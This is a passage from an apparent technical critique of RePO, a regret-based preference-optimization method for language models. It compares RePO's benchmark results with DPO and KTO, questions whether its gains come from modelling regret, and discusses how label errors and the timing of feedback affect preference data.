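| | MATH | 53.4% | 54.4% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Arena-Hard | 44.5% | 63.9% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| | GSM8K | 87.9% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| | MATH | 56.7% | 67.4% | 65.5% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 44.5% | 61.6% | not tested | 62.2% |
| | MATH | 13.5% | 19.5% | not tested | 21.3% |
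| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 77.6% | 84.6% | not tested | 80.4% |
| | MATH | 34.6% | 42.8% | not tested | 46.5% |

RePO and its variant beat DPO in every row, sometimes by a wide margin. The results against KTO were mixed. KTO won on Arena-Hard at both sizes, on MATH with the 4B model, and on GSM8K with Llama Instruct. RePO had the highest plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2 at both sizes. With the smaller model, its rate was 43.7%, compared with 38.9% for KTO and 25.8% for DPO.

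These figures come from greedy decoding, which gives one result per model. When the researchers sampled answers with five random seeds, KTO led RePO more clearly with the 4B model, by 91.7% to 89.4% on GSM8K and 66.7% to 63.8% on MATH. With the 1.7B model, RePO did better than KTO (20.5% to 16.4%) on Minerva, a math benchmark unlike the training data.

Part of RePO's lead over DPO in math may come from tuning. For math, Kim and colleagues tuned only RePO and RePO_det, which they trained with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. DPO left the 4B model worse at MATH than before training (56.7%, down from 61.2%), which suggests its settings were poor. The comparison on general instructions was fairer, since they tuned the methods on the 1.7B model and all of them ended up with the same learning rate.

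### Do the gains come from regret?

The labels give little reason to think so, because they came from GPT-5-mini and an answer checker. Kim and colleagues' conference abstract, however, mentions "human-annotated preference datasets".

The math labels depend only on whether the final answer is right, so partial return describes them correctly, with a reward at the end of the response. RePO's regret doesn't, because it also penalizes a solution if its writer was likely to go wrong, which has no effect on the labels. RePO still beat DPO on these problems, so its advantage must come from how the loss trains the model or from the tuning, not from a more accurate description of the labels.

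The extra term changes the training in a way unrelated to raters. DPO weights every token's log-probability equally. RePO adds an average over later tokens to each token's score, so later tokens appear in more averages. In a 100-token response, the extra term adds 0.01 to the weight of the second token, 0.68 to that of the 50th and 5.18 to that of the last. Math solutions usually end with the answer, so RePO gives the most weight to the tokens that decide whether a solution is right.

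The probabilities under μ have a more limited role. They stay fixed during training, so they affect a pair's weight but not the direction of its update. This may be why RePO_det does nearly as well without them. They do seem to help on AlpacaEval 2, where RePO's plain win rate was 2.2 points higher than RePO_det's with the smaller model and 4.6 points higher with the larger one.

Adding an ordinary likelihood (imitation) term to DPO can also help. Regularized preference optimization, which does this, reached 63.4% on MATH with the 4B model, compared with 56.7% for DPO and 65.5% for RePO. With the 1.7B model, though, it did worse than DPO, so a likelihood term alone doesn't fully explain RePO's advantage.

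The masked-solution experiment described earlier has a similar problem. In that experiment, adding pairs of a complete and a cut-off solution helped DPO but not RePO. Kim and colleagues conclude that the human tendency to judge incomplete reasoning pessimistically is already built into RePO, while DPO has to learn it from data. As further evidence, they report that the extra pairs moved DPO's token scores closer to RePO's, reducing the mean squared difference from 0.073 to 0.056 with the 1.7B model.

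But in each of these pairs, the two solutions are identical up to the cut, so their log-ratios cancel over that part. The remaining difference comes mainly from the removed ending, so DPO learns to make the endings of correct solutions more likely. RePO's extra term already puts most of its weight on endings. The two methods could therefore become more similar for reasons unrelated to how people judge unfinished work.

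The size of DPO's improvement is also uncertain. In the experiment, the 1.7B model gained 5.2 points on GSM8K, but the gain is only 0.4 points when measured from the 77.3% that DPO reached without extra pairs in the main results. The 4B model's MATH score with DPO and no extra pairs also differs between the two sets of results, at 63.7% in one and 56.7% in the other. That 7-point difference is nearly as large as RePO's lead over DPO in the main table.

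An ablation could test whether RePO's gains depend on knowing which model wrote the text. The developer would keep RePO's extra term and its weights, but take μ from the probabilities that a different model of similar skill gives to each response. If accuracy stayed the same, the gains would not depend on knowing the writer. If it fell, μ would matter for training, but that still wouldn't show that people judge this way. Researchers would need to test that by having people compare unfinished responses while knowing how well each writer usually finishes.

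### Other flaws in comparison data

Mislabeled comparisons can do more harm than assuming the wrong preference model. In Ji and Wan's 2026 experiments, swapping labels lowered DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.7 points, whereas choosing the usual form of regret instead of partial return changes no predicted label for ordinary pairs. But the swaps were artificial and random, and real raters' mistakes may follow patterns that do more or less damage.

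The timing of a label can matter even more than the choice of preference model. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues (2025), training on feedback given after a simulated outcome cut the share of people who regretted their purchase by nearly two-thirds. Switching from the partial-return model to the regret model would not have fixed the labels given before the outcome, because the regret model assumes the labeler knows what was best, and the simulated customer had mistaken beliefs about that.

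These results use different measures, so they don't give an exact ranking. The delivery game also shows that the preference model can matter a lot when data are scarce or the pairs are poorly chosen. But a developer who collects ordinary comparisons of finished answers has more to gain from checking whether raters can verify what they read than from deciding whether raters judge by reward or regret.
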